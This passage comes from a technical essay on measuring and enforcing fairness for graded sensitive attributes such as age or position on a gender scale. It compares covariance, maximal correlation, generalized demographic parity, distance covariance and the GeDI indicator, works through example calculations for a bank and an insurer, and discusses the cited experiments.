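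The same problem arises for the four people described earlier, whose scores satisfy parity on each of two traits. According to the fairret appendix, the source of the example, the person with neither trait gets 0.3 and so fares worse than the others.

Recalculating from the listed values gives a different result. The person with neither trait scores 0.7, the same as the person with both, and the two people with exactly one trait score 0.3. The printed formula also wrongly divides by the share of people who have a given trait, 0.5, which would give 0.35 for the person with both traits. Dividing by the share who have both, 0.25, gives the 0.7 in the appendix.

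The slip changes who is worse off, but it does not affect the conclusion that parity on each trait can coexist with unequal treatment of combinations. No choice of scores could produce the pattern described in the appendix, because with one person per combination, parity on both traits requires the person with both traits to have the same score as the person with neither, and the two people with exactly one trait to have the same score as each other.

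This example is another form of the dip. If a person's degree is the fraction of the two traits they have, it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The average scores at these degrees are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7, so people in the middle again do worse than those at either end.

When the combinations differ in size, the smallest can fare worst. If both traits satisfy parity, then multiplying the number of people in a combination by their gap from the overall rate gives the same absolute value for all four combinations. A combination with a quarter as many people as another therefore has a gap four times as large. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) gives an example in which gender and skin tone each satisfy parity at 50%. Darker-skinned women, who are a minority, do worst, followed by lighter-skinned men.

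Directly checking the combinations avoids the problem. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* points out that fairness across all combinations also guarantees fairness for each trait, because a trait's rate is an average of the rates of the combinations that include it.

### Can intersectional measures identify the cause?

Several existing measures compare the positive rates of each combination, so they would easily find the difference between 0.7 and 0.3 in the four-person example. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, asked whether such measures can also distinguish a disadvantage specific to a combination from two separate disadvantages that add up. They care about this because legal frameworks in the European Union and the United States often don't explicitly provide for claims that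 can't be split into claims about single traits. One of their examples, Parris v. Trinity College Dublin, involves a graded attribute, age. In their account, age and sexual orientation together produced a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone.

They measure the part specific to the combination as

rate with both traits − rate with only the first − rate with only the second + rate with neither,

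which is zero when the effects of the two traits simply add up.

Kanubala and Valera generated five datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each, with gender and race as yes-or-no attributes. One dataset had no bias, and another had bias on a single attribute. In the third, gender and race had separate effects that added up. The fourth had an effect only for people with both traits, and the fifth had all of these effects. They applied four measures to the loan decisions and rescaled the results to make them comparable.

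All four measures were close to zero when there was no bias, and they rose steadily as Kanubala and Valera strengthened the effect of the combination. But they rose in much the same way when the separate effects grew stronger, and they were higher for the dataset with separate effects than for the one with only a combination effect. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures often fail to detect discrimination that is specific to a combination. Their results better support the narrower conclusion that the measures detect the disparity but cannot identify its source.

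The comparison between datasets also may not isolate purely intersectional discrimination. By their definition, such discrimination leaves no gap on either trait alone, as in the four-person example. Their data need not meet this definition, because the combination effect applies only to people with both traits. Suppose half the women are black, and the effect lowers black women's approval rate from 60% to 20% while the three other groups stay at 60%. Women's overall rate would then be 40% and men's 60%, a gap of 20 points on sex alone.

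A small calculation with four groups of equal size confirms the narrower conclusion. At the first bank, the positive rate is 70% for people with both traits or neither and 30% for people with exactly one. At the second bank, it is 30% for people with both traits, 50% for those with exactly one and 70% for those with neither. The two banks have the same lowest, highest and average rates, and the same values on all four measures, but the formula above gives 0.8 for the first bank and 0 for the second.

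Kanubala and Valera tested only binary attributes and left continuous ones to future research. For three degrees, the counterpart of their formula is the rate at 1, minus twice the rate at 0.5, plus the rate at 0. At the bank with the non-binary applicants, this is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8, no matter how many people are at each degree.

### Adding a column

Defenders of linear measures can reply that the limit is openly stated and easy to overcome. Even a tutorial for the fairret software, *Complex Sensitive Features*, includes the warning in a parenthesis, stating that the statistic weighted by age will be close to the overall one if age does not "(linearly)" influence the outcome.

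The warning applies to the tutorial's results. Its classifier predicts which of 195,665 Californians earn more than $50,000, and the fairness statistic is the average score of those who do. This average is 0.697 overall and 0.695 when weighted by age. Of the twelve columns for age, sex and race, age shows the smallest discrepancy. Scores could be equal at every age, but the youngest and oldest high earners could also both score lower than those in between, with opposite effects on the weighted average that cancel out.

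The remedy is to add another column to the measure, S(1 − S), which is 0 for people at either end of the scale and 0.25 for people at the midpoint. At the bank, the rate weighted by this column is (0.25 × 20) / (0.25 × 100), or 20%, compared with 56% overall. A separate indicator, equal to 1 for non-binary people and 0 for everyone else, gives the same 20%. Both columns work just as well when men outnumber women, because both are 0 for people at the ends. The framework accepts any number of columns, and the constraint remains linear in the decisions.

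In *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems*, Aswani and Olfat (2019) turn this idea into a general procedure. They require zero covariance between the powers of the attribute and the powers of the output, up to a chosen level. They prove that, given enough data, the constraints come to enforce independence as the level rises. For a yes-or-no decision, only the powers of the attribute matter, because 0 and 1 do not change when squared. If the attribute has k possible degrees, its first k − 1 powers are enough to rule out every difference in positive rates, so S and S² are enough for three degrees. The drawback is that the method needs one constraint for each combination of powers, and these multiply when there are several attributes or the output is a number.

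The choice of column also affects how serious a violation looks. If S has zero covariance with the decision, then S² has zero covariance exactly when S(1 − S) does, so the two columns impose the same requirement. But at the bank, the rate weighted by S² is 57.9%, less than two points from the overall rate, while the rate weighted by S(1 − S) is 36 points from the overall rate. An auditor who added the S² column and allowed deviations of up to five points would still approve the bank.

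### Choosing the column beforehand

For every pattern there is a column that would reveal it, but the analyst has to suspect the pattern first. Suppose equal numbers of people have degrees of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their positive rates are 40%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 60%. The overall rate is 50%, and weighting by either S or S(1 − S) also gives 50%. Both columns therefore show parity, although people at 0.25 are more than twice as likely to get a loan as people at 0.75. The cube of S would reveal the difference, but an analyst worried about a dip in the middle would have no reason to include it.

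The analyst also has to know whether the harm depends on a person's position on the scale or on their identity. Surveys such as the Pew Research Center's find many men and women at the midpoint of a gender scale. Suppose only 20 of the bank's 100 applicants at 0.5 are non-binary, and the bank refuses all 20 but approves 60% of the other 80. The approval rate weighted by S(1 − S) is 48%, against 58.8% overall, which suggests a moderate disadvantage for everyone in the middle. The indicator for non-binary people shows that their approval rate is 0%. If the bank instead penalised everyone who rated themselves at 0.5, the indicator would miss most of the people affected.

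The indicator requires information that people may not want to give. Buyl and De Bie warn that disclosing someone's gender identity can lead to serious physical or social harm, and that members of disadvantaged groups may distrust those who ask for it. Using S(1 − S) avoids asking people another question, but only because it treats everyone with the same degree alike.

They also describe the reliance on foresight as a general limitation of fairness work. Companies can test only for biases that someone has anticipated, and some appear only after deployment. A technology worker they quote describes the alternative: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

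Testing many columns reduces the need for foresight but creates other problems. Buyl and De Bie consider it unrealistic to require parity for every combination of traits, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and each contains few people. Kearns and colleagues estimate that the sample needed to check all combinations grows only in proportion to the number of traits, and they see computing time as the greater obstacle. However, their measure multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a large gap in a small group gets a low score. At the original bank, the 36-point gap for non-binary people becomes 3.6 points.

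An auditor also cannot test every possible group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Graded attributes make such a group especially easy to construct. If the bank records ages to the day and no two applicants share a birth date, an auditor can define a column that equals 1 at the ages of the refused applicants and 0 at all others. The positive rate weighted by that column is zero for any bank that has refused an applicant.

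## The case for requiring full independence

An auditor who sees the bank's decisions first can always construct a column that shows a disparity in that batch of applicants, but the same column would probably show none in the next batch. It is more reasonable to require independence, which means that no column shows a disparity in the whole population from which the applicants come.

Mary and colleagues argue for independence by starting with fairness between groups. Demographic parity between women and men holds exactly when the decision is independent of gender. Equal opportunity holds exactly when the decision is independent of gender among people with a favourable true outcome. Neither condition depends on the number of groups, so both apply unchanged to age, financial status or mixed ethnic ancestry, without thresholds. On this view, covariance works for two groups only because zero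 covariance is equivalent to independence in that case, and fairness should require independence where the two differ.

### Maximal correlation

Ordinary correlation responds only to straight-line trends, but transforming the variables first can reveal other patterns. At the bank whose approval rate dips at degree 0.5, S has no correlation with the decision, whereas a column equal to 1 at 0.5 and 0 elsewhere does. Maximal correlation, or HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, is the correlation that remains after the best possible choice of transformations:

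HGR(S, f) = the largest value of corr(u(S), v(f)) over all functions u and v.

Here f can be a decision or a score. HGR lies between 0 and 1, and it is zero only under independence. To see why, take any set A of degrees and any set B of outcomes. Let u(S) be 1 if S is in A and 0 otherwise, and let v(f) be 1 if f is in B and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is

P(S in A and f in B) − P(S in A) × P(f in B).

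If HGR is zero, this difference cannot be positive. It cannot be negative either, because replacing u by −u would then give a positive correlation. So the difference is zero for every A and B, which is the definition of independence.

At the other extreme, HGR is 1 if some function of the degree always equals some function of the outcome. This is true of the insurer that quotes every thirty-year-old 500 dollars and every sixty-year-old either 300 or 700. If u is 1 for thirty-year-olds and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 for quotes of 500 and 0 otherwise, then u and v are always equal. HGR is therefore 1, although the average quote is the same at both ages.

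Maximal correlation also does not depend on how the scale is spaced. Income in dollars and the logarithm of income give the same value, because every function of one is also a function of the other.

### The formula for yes-or-no decisions

When f can only be 0 or 1, transforming it achieves nothing, because every function of f is a straight line through two points. Only u matters. The covariance of u(S) with f equals its covariance with E[f | S], the positive rate at the person's degree. Relative to the spread of u(S), this covariance is largest when u(S) is E[f | S] itself. Substituting that choice gives

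HGR² = Var(E[f | S]) / Var(f),

the share of the variance in decisions that the degree explains. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, prove an equivalent formula for attributes with finitely many values.

At the bank, 90% of applicants have a rate 4 points above the overall 56%, and 10% have a rate 36 points below it. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.0144, and the denominator is 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.2464. The ratio is 0.058, and its square root, the maximal correlation, is about 0.24, even though the covariance is 0.

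The maximal correlation can be low even when the disadvantage is large for the people who suffer it. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants were non-binary, the same 40-point gap would give a maximal correlation of 0.08.

### Estimating maximal correlation for scores

If the attribute and the score each have only a few possible values, the maximal correlation follows from a table. The entry for degree i and score j is

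P(S = i, f = j) / √(P(S = i) × P(f = j)).

A table's singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest is always 1 for this table, and the second largest is the maximal correlation, a result that Baharlouei and colleagues take from Witsenhausen (1975). At each training step, they use the table to find the transformation of the attribute that correlates most strongly with the classifier's output, then adjust the classifier to reduce that correlation. They prove that this procedure approaches a point where small adjustments bring almost no further improvement.

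Ages in days and scores with many decimals do not fit into such a table. Mary and colleagues therefore penalise an upper bound, the chi-squared divergence. For a table it is

χ² = Σ P(S = i, f = j)² / (P(S = i) × P(f = j)) − 1,

where the sum runs over all entries, and for continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum. The bound follows from a fact that also appears in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020): the squares of a table's singular values add up to the squares of its entries. Subtracting 1 removes the largest singular value and leaves the sum of the other squares, which cannot be smaller than HGR².

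For yes-or-no decisions there are only two singular values, so the bound is exact, and χ² at the bank is also 0.058. For scores, the bound can be loose. If a score and an attribute follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, HGR² is 0.81 but χ² is 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3.

Computing the integral requires estimating how common each combination of degree and score is. Mary and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observation and adds up the curves. The penalty works on small batches of data, so it suits deep networks. Grari and colleagues object that the standard rule for the width of the curves does not work for all data, and that a loose bound may penalise useful models too heavily.

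They instead propose training two networks against the predictor. One network transforms the score and the other transforms the attribute. Both outputs are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of their product estimates the maximal correlation. The two networks are trained to increase this estimate, while the predictor is trained to reduce a weighted sum of its own error and the estimate.

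Grari and colleagues tested the idea on an imaginary home insurer. Policy prices depended on floor area, which depended on the policyholder's age along a curve, with no linear correlation between the two. An ordinary network's prices varied visibly with age, although their linear correlation with age was close to zero. With the penalty, the average price stayed near 226 euros at every age, and the squared error rose by about 10%. Mary and colleagues' density-based method did about equally well.

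### Other measures of dependence

Jiang and colleagues argue that an upper bound cannot rank algorithms, because a lower bound does not guarantee less unfairness. In symbols, their own measure, generalized demographic parity, is

GDP = E[ |E[f | S] − E[f]| ].

At the bank it is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.072. It also takes fewer operations to compute than maximal correlation. With M grid points along the scale and N people, the number grows as M × N rather than M² × (M + N). With 100 grid points and 1,000 people, that is 100,000 compared with 11 million.

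The advantage disappears when there are many attributes. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* calculates that ten numeric attributes with 18 grid values each would require about 3.6 trillion grid points. It proposes DPVar, the variance of E[f | S], which is the numerator in the formula for HGR². To estimate it, a second network learns to predict the first network's output from the attributes, so no grid is needed.

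Both measures depend only on averages. Averages are enough to establish independence for yes-or-no decisions, but not in general. Both measures are zero for the insurer with equal average quotes, even though its quotes still depend on the sensitive attribute. Kong and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a GDP of zero implies independence in general.

Distance covariance compares pairs of people. Let (S, f), (S′, f′) and (S″, f″) describe three people drawn at random. Then

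dCov² = E[|S − S′| × |f − f′|] + E[|S − S′|] × E[|f − f′|] − 2 × E[|S − S′| × |f − f″|].

The first term is large if people far apart in degree also tend to be far apart in outcome, and the other two terms remove what would occur by chance. The result is zero only if degree and outcome are independent. The same formula can cover age, gender and ethnicity together by treating each person's attributes as a list and replacing |S − S′| with the distance between two lists.

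Kernel independence measures, the best known of which is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, use the same formula with similarities in place of distances. What they can detect depends on the similarity function, or kernel. If the similarity of two numbers is their product, the formula reduces to the square of the covariance and again fails to detect the dip at the bank. Baharlouei and colleagues note that richer kernels avoid this problem but can require too much computation.

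| Measure | Value at the bank | Zero only under independence, even for scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | No |
| Maximal correlation | 0.24 | Yes |
| Generalized demographic parity | 0.072 | No |
| DPVar | 0.0144 | No |
| Squared distance covariance | 0.0013 | Yes |

Distance covariance values are not comparable across datasets. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* warns that the measure has no common scale, so users have to find a suitable penalty weight for each dataset.

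### Independence for later uses of the data

Kong and colleagues consider an organisation that recodes people's data into a new set of numbers, Z, from which others will build their own predictors. Equal averages of Z at every age would not make those predictors fair, since one of them might square Z or apply a cut-off. The distribution of Z has to be the same at every age. They measure departures from this with the expectation of integral probability metrics:

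EIPM = E over S of [ the largest value of |E[v(Z) | S] − E[v(Z)]| over test functions v ].

For each degree of the sensitive attribute, the measure finds the test function whose average at that degree differs most from its overall average. It then averages these differences over the population. The measure limits the generalized demographic parity (GDP) of every later predictor in the set of test functions. Kong and colleagues choose a set for which a formula gives the largest difference directly, so training needs no adversary. Such sets usually contain smooth functions, so the guarantee mainly covers smooth predictors.

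In a simulation with 100 people and a known true value, an estimator that gives more weight to people at nearby degrees was much more accurate than estimates made by dividing the scale into two, three or four bins. Adding bins made the binned estimates more biased.

They then predicted income in the Adult data, with age as the sensitive attribute, and crime rates in American communities, with the Black share of the population as the attribute. Over five random splits, their method balanced accuracy and GDP on new data better than penalizing GDP, penalizing maximal correlation, or training against an adversary. On the Adult data, methods designed for two groups, applied to ages above and below the median, reduced GDP only up to a point. Using more groups helped only up to about ten groups for the Adult data and three for the crime data.

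### Independence given the true outcome

Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, repeat Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity, that a perfect predictor can violate it and a poor one can satisfy it. They therefore require independence given the true outcome Y, which they call separation. When the decision and outcome are both yes-or-no, separation is equalized odds, and equal opportunity is the part of it that applies to people with Y = 1. The earlier formula holds for equal opportunity when restricted to those people, so HGR² is the share of the variance in decisions about them that degree explains.

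When Y is a number, such as the cost of a claim, few people share the same value. Xi and Yu measure violations by conditional mutual information:

I = E[ log( P(S | Y, f) / P(S | Y) ) ],

with densities in place of probabilities when S is continuous. They estimate it by training one model to predict the attribute from the true outcome alone, and another to predict it from the outcome and the prediction f together. If f adds nothing, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

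Xi and Yu's remedy, FairReweighing, changes the training data instead of the training procedure. It builds on an older method, Reweighing, which weights each person by how common their combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. If older applicants who repay are half as common as they would be if age and repayment were unrelated, each counts twice. FairReweighing replaces these frequencies with estimated densities. Xi and Yu prove that it achieves separation in the training data under an independence assumption. On synthetic and real data, it improved separation more than existing methods for numerical predictions while keeping accuracy high. Because the weights are fixed before training, any learning algorithm can use them.

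### What independence costs

The loss of accuracy from pursuing independence varies greatly. Grari and colleagues trained networks on three real datasets, with and without their adversarial penalty. The table gives average results on new data over five random splits.

| Prediction | Records | Sensitive attribute | Squared error | Maximal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child poverty in census tracts | About 74,000 | Percentage of women | 0.274 → 0.526 | 0.212 → 0.057 |
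| Cost of motor claims | 36,311 | Driver's age | 0.945 → 0.971 | 0.201 → 0.072 |
| Violent crime in communities | 1,994 | Share of one ethnic group | 0.384 → 0.781 | 0.732 → 0.356 |

For motor claims, the error rose by 3%. It nearly doubled for child poverty and slightly more than doubled for crime, where a considerable correlation remained. Only the motor result concerns a graded attribute of individuals. The other two concern attributes of places, such as the percentage of women in a census tract.

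*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* reports tests of distance covariance as a training penalty on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, with gender, ethnicity and age as the protected attributes. One version of the penalty joins the attributes into a single list. Another, joint distance covariance, also counts dependence among the attributes themselves. Changing the predictions cannot remove that dependence, and training became unstable at high penalty weights.

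| Penalty | Accuracy | Share of prediction variance explained by group averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 25.0% |
| Joined attributes | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Joint distance covariance | 64.6% | 10.5% |

The share in the last column is the same ratio as in the formula for yes-or-no decisions. For scores, the square root of this share is a lower bound on the maximal correlation, so 9.1%, taken at face value, means a maximal correlation of at least 0.30. Statistical tests still rejected independence for both penalised models, because the penalty weights were chosen to reduce disparities with an acceptable trade-off, not to remove them. Age was treated as a number in training, but one of the main fairness scores was calculated with age divided into three bins.

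The penalty worked better on 100,000 motor policies. With the joined attributes, the explained share fell from 8.1% to 0.6%, and the prediction error (Poisson deviance) rose by less than 1%. However, the attributes were gender and region, neither of which is graded.

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* questions whether scores need full independence. If the concern is that some people receive lower credit scores or salary recommendations on average, equal averages are enough, and requiring identical distributions may reduce accuracy without further addressing that concern. Suppose a lender has longer records for older applicants, so their scores are more spread out. Independence would require equal spreads, which the lender might achieve by ignoring part of the records.

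A defender of independence can reply that the spread of scores matters once someone applies a cut-off, because equal average scores can then give unequal approval rates. Equal averages are therefore a reasonable goal for prices, which people pay in full, but a risky one for scores used in decisions.

The experiments with DPVar show that targeting averages directly can work, but they don't show how much accuracy models lose when independence is required. In a simulation, the average of one feature varied with the attribute, while only the spread of another feature did. One of the two proposed training methods almost exactly matched the best attainable balance between accuracy and DPVar. The kernel penalty in the comparison responded only to linear association and missed the pattern in the averages, so it did not fairly represent methods that require independence.

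On 21 public datasets with artificially chosen sensitive attributes, the other proposed method had the lowest error most often at each of three limits on DPVar. On the crime data, with ten demographic attributes, the kernel penalty did about as well as both proposed methods over most of the range. Because that penalty did not require full independence, its result does not show how much full independence would increase error.

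### Correlation in noise

The most serious objection to maximal correlation is that a search over all transformations finds patterns in any finite dataset, including patterns produced by chance. If no two applicants share a birth date, a transformation of age that equals 1 for the ages of refused applicants and 0 for all others matches the decisions perfectly. The maximal correlation in the sample is then 1, even if the bank is fair.

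Coarser scales reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose 1,000 people rate themselves in whole percentages from 0 to 100, which gives 101 degrees, and the bank decides by lottery. About ten people share each degree, and by luck some degrees will have higher approval rates than others. If every degree occurs, these accidental differences explain on average

(101 − 1) / (1,000 − 1) = 100/999, or about 10%,

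of the variance in decisions. The square root is 0.32, so a lottery looks worse than the bank that approves non-binary applicants at a third of the usual rate, whose maximal correlation is 0.24. With only three degrees, the corresponding figure for a lottery is about 0.04.

Generalized demographic parity has the same weakness if the auditor computes a separate rate at each degree. For a lottery that approves 56% of these 1,000 people, the measure would be roughly 0.125, compared with 0.072 for the real disparity at the bank. Averaging over nearby degrees reduces the noise, but it also blurs any narrow dip.

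An auditor can allow for chance by randomly shuffling the degrees among people, recomputing the measure many times, and checking how often the shuffled data give a value as high as the real data. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* uses such tests but advises against using them to choose a penalty weight, because in a large enough sample even trivial dependence is statistically significant.

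Shuffling does not solve the problem in training, where the penalty pushes the predictor to remove accidental patterns as well as real ones. Kong and colleagues found signs of this on the Adult and crime data, where the direct penalty on GDP achieved a lower training loss than their own method but did worse on new data. They attribute the worse result to overfitting. On two datasets from a Slovak social network, the methods performed about equally well.

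Different estimators can also give different values for the same predictions. For the penalised crime model of Grari and colleagues, the maximal correlation on the test data was 0.356 with the neural estimator, 0.171 with one that uses random wave-shaped transformations, and 0.097 with density estimation. The test set had only about 400 communities. The neural estimator's higher value might reflect real dependence that the others fail to detect, or it might come from fitting noise.

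Grari and colleagues favour the first explanation. In simulations with 500 pairs of values, some with added noise, their estimator gave the highest values, and they took this as evidence that it was the most accurate. They were right when there was no noise, since the true value was 1, but with noise a higher value could equally result from overfitting.

### Polynomials of limited order

Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, respond by restricting the search. They allow only polynomials as transformations:

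u(S) = a₁S + a₂S² + … + aₕSʰ and v(f) = b₁f + b₂f² + … + bₖfᵏ.

In HGR-KB, the user chooses the orders h and k, and the method finds the coefficients that give the highest correlation. With h = k = 1, the result is the absolute value of ordinary correlation. Raising either order cannot lower this value, so the user can raise them one at a time until the gain becomes negligible.

Order 2 is enough for the bank because a quadratic can pass through any three rates, so the measure equals the full maximal correlation, 0.24. For the lottery with 101 degrees, a cubic in S explains on average 3/999 of the variance in decisions, a correlation of about 0.05 instead of 0.32.

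Giuliani and Lombardi examined three pairs of variables: income and child poverty in census data, the white share of the population and violent crime in American communities, and age and income in the Adult data. In each case, orders of about 3 captured nearly all the correlation measured at higher orders, while lower orders underestimated it.

A faster version, HGR-SK, transforms only one variable at a time and keeps the larger of the two results. This turns the calculation into ordinary least-squares regression, which ran nearly a hundred times faster than the full method's optimisation. HGR-SK can miss relations in which both variables need a non-linear transformation. This limitation doesn't affect yes-or-no decisions, because transforming f has no effect there.

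The polynomials also make the result easier to check. A large coefficient on S² points to a difference between the middle and the ends of the attribute's range, and the auditor can plot the curve. Two runs on the same data give the same answer, which matters if a regulator has to verify it. The neural method and the random wave-shaped transformations can give a different value each time, and the density-based method doesn't produce explicit transformations to plot.

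In exchange, Giuliani and Lombardi give up the guarantee that a value of zero means independence. Suppose each of the 101 degrees has the same number of people, and the bank treats only those at exactly 50 worse than everyone else. The correlation obtained with the best cubic is about a ninth of the true maximal correlation, because no cubic can drop sharply at one point and stay flat elsewhere. A polynomial of much higher order would fit the dip, but it would also fit more chance patterns if the bank decided by lottery. A single indicator column for the midpoint would capture the dip, but only if someone had thought to include that column.

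## The case for choosing in advance which differences count

As a compromise between zero covariance and full independence, the auditor can declare which patterns of dependence would be objectionable before looking at the decisions, then test for those. One reason to do this is that some differences have an acceptable explanation. An insurer can more easily defend premiums that rise steadily with age than premiums that jump for people in their forties, but a measure that reacts to every difference does not distinguish between them.

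Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) also make a practical argument in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*. Every working version of maximal correlation has to restrict its search for transformations, through settings such as the width of the smoothing curves or the design of a neural network. These settings determine which patterns the measure can find, but an auditor cannot easily work out those patterns from the settings. Giuliani et al. propose stating the restriction openly as a list of basis functions, which are chosen functions of the degree, such as its square or an indicator for an interval.

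### Fitting a curve to the decisions

Their indicator, Generalized Disparate Impact or GeDI, comes from an ordinary regression. The auditor chooses basis functions b₁ to bₖ and finds the coefficients for which the curve

c₀ + c₁b₁(S) + … + cₖbₖ(S)

comes closest to the outcomes y, in the sense that the average squared difference is as small as possible. GeDI is the sum of the absolute coefficients, without the constant c₀:

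GeDI = |c₁| + … + |cₖ|.

If S is the only basis function, this is |cov(S, y) / var(S)|, the steepness of the best-fitting straight line. When S codes two groups as 0 and 1, this equals the gap between their average outcomes. Giuliani and colleagues mostly use powers of S up to a chosen order. Order 2 adds S², so the curve can turn once, and order 3 adds S³, so it can turn twice.

The bank's approval rates are 60%, 20% and 60% at degrees 0, 0.5 and 1. At order 1, the indicator is 0. At order 2, the curve 0.6 − 1.6S + 1.6S² passes through all three rates, so the coefficients of S and S² are −1.6 and 1.6, and the indicator is 3.2.

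Fitting the basis functions together also avoids the misleading diagnosis that covariance gives when one end of the scale has more people than the other. The table compares the two versions of the bank, each with 100 non-binary applicants. The indicator M equals 1 at degree 0.5 and 0 elsewhere.

| Basis functions | Coefficients with 450 men and 450 women | Coefficients with 650 men and 250 women |
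|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | −0.043 |
| S and S² | −1.6 and 1.6 | −1.6 and 1.6 |
| S and M | 0 and −0.4 | 0 and −0.4 |

With S alone, the second bank seems to disadvantage women. Adding either S² or M corrects this, but M's coefficient is easier to interpret because it is the gap between the middle rate and the average of the rates at the two ends, here 40 percentage points.

The value of 3.2 at order 2 cannot be read this way, and it depends on how the auditor records the scale. If S runs from 0 to 100, the coefficients are −0.016 and 0.00016, and the indicator is about 0.016. If the auditor measures S from the midpoint, so that it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the indicator is 1.6. Values at different orders are not comparable either. In the earlier example of five equally common degrees with rates of 40%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 60%, the indicator is 0 at orders 1 and 2 but 16.2 at order 3. That is five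 times the bank's value, although the largest gap between two rates is 40 points in both cases. An auditor therefore has to fix the units and the order, and compare the result with a benchmark. Giuliani and colleagues express their results as a percentage of the value in the original data.

### Averages and units

Maximal correlation also depends on differences in spread, which Giuliani and colleagues consider a drawback when only averages matter. The insurer whose quotes vary only among sixty-year-olds has a maximal correlation of 1 but a GeDI of 0, because its average quote is the same at both ages. GeDI transforms the attribute but not the outcome, so it depends only on the average outcome at each degree. Giuliani and colleagues argue that a spread that grows with the attribute may come from a third factor that raises no ethical concern. This objection doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions,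 because the positive rate determines the whole distribution.

They also object that maximal correlation does not depend on scale. Suppose a company pays everyone 30,000 dollars plus 400 dollars for each year of age, then cuts the supplement to 4 dollars. The pay gap between a twenty-year-old and a sixty-year-old shrinks from 16,000 dollars to 160. The maximal correlation stays at 1, because age still determines pay exactly, while the order-1 indicator falls from 400 to 4.

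This objection also matters little for yes-or-no decisions, because nobody can shrink an approval the way the company shrank the supplement. If the bank raised the approval rate for non-binary applicants from 20% to 40%, its maximal correlation would fall from 0.24 to 0.12. The case for GeDI on these grounds is strongest for prices, salaries and scores.

### Permitting one pattern and forbidding another

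An auditor can set a separate limit for each coefficient, for example allowing a linear trend but no curvature. At the bank, a zero coefficient for S² requires the rate at 0.5 to lie halfway between the rates for men and women. A limit of 0.05 on the coefficient of S then allows those two rates to differ by up to five percentage points. Any remaining disparity is a single slope, which is easy to report.

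Giuliani and colleagues first tested such constraints without training a model. They used two datasets: the Adult income data, with age as the attribute, and data on violent crime in American communities, with the Black share of the population as the attribute. They changed the recorded outcomes as little as possible until the constraints held, then divided the attribute into bins and measured the remaining disparity between them. When they forbade any turns, a higher order usually left less disparity, regardless of the number of bins. In a few cases with three or five bins, the disparity grew, which they attribute to where the bin boundaries cut the curve.

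The results were less reliable in trained models. Giuliani and colleagues aimed to reduce the order-5 indicator to 20% of the order-1 indicator's value in the original data. The table shows their results for random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees) with one limit on the sum of the coefficients.

| Model | Performance on new data | Indicator in training | Indicator on new data |
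|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, no constraint | 63% of variance explained | 170% | 203% |
| Crime, constrained | 46% of variance explained | 24% | 69% |
| Income, no constraint | 85% correct | 340% | 376% |
| Income, constrained | 79% correct | 20% | 57% |

The unconstrained models exaggerated the disparities in the original data. The constraint reduced them considerably but missed its target on new data, possibly because the curve was too flexible. When Giuliani and colleagues coded race as a yes-or-no attribute in the crime data, which leaves only order 1, the constrained forest reached 24% in training and 28% on new data. But the curve's flexibility cannot fully explain the miss, because the figures were 20% and 72% for sex in the income data, which also has two values. A short list of basis functions limits overfitting by the measure, but a flexible model can still learn to satisfy the constraint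 only on the training data.

### Several attributes at once

A list of powers becomes long when several attributes interact. With three numeric attributes there are 19 products of powers up to a total order of 3, and with ten there are 285. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*, therefore replace the list with a neural network. The network turns all of a person's attributes into one number, g, and training adjusts it to make

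cov(g, y) / (standard deviation of g)

as large as possible. For an unrestricted network, the maximum is the standard deviation of the average outcome across all combinations of attributes, which is the square root of DPVar. At the bank it is 0.12.

A limit on this quantity also limits the disparity for every attribute alone and for every smaller set of attributes. Giuliani and Lombardi criticise Kearns and colleagues' measure for letting an auditor neglect small groups, but their own measure also gives small groups less weight. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants were non-binary, the same 40-point gap would give 0.04 instead of 0.12. For two groups, the new version under their revised constraint equals the difference in average outcomes multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is one group's share, although Giuliani and Lombardi write that it still equals the difference itself. At the bank that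 approves 50% of 200 men and 35% of 100 women, it is therefore 0.07, not 0.15.

Giuliani and Lombardi compared a limit on the joint indicator with separate limits for each attribute, aiming to reduce each indicator to 20% of its original value. On the Adult data, with gender, race and age, the joint limit reduced the joint indicator to 25% of its original value on new data, while the separate limits reduced it to 38%. Prediction loss rose by similar amounts, 18% with the joint limit and 16% with the separate limits. On a dataset of only 649 students, the joint indicator fell to 11% of its original value in training but only to 65% on new data.

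This extension loses the main attraction of the original indicator. The network finds the pattern, so nobody declares it in advance or can read it from a few coefficients. In this respect the extension resembles the methods that pursue full independence, although it still uses only averages.

### Bins as basis functions

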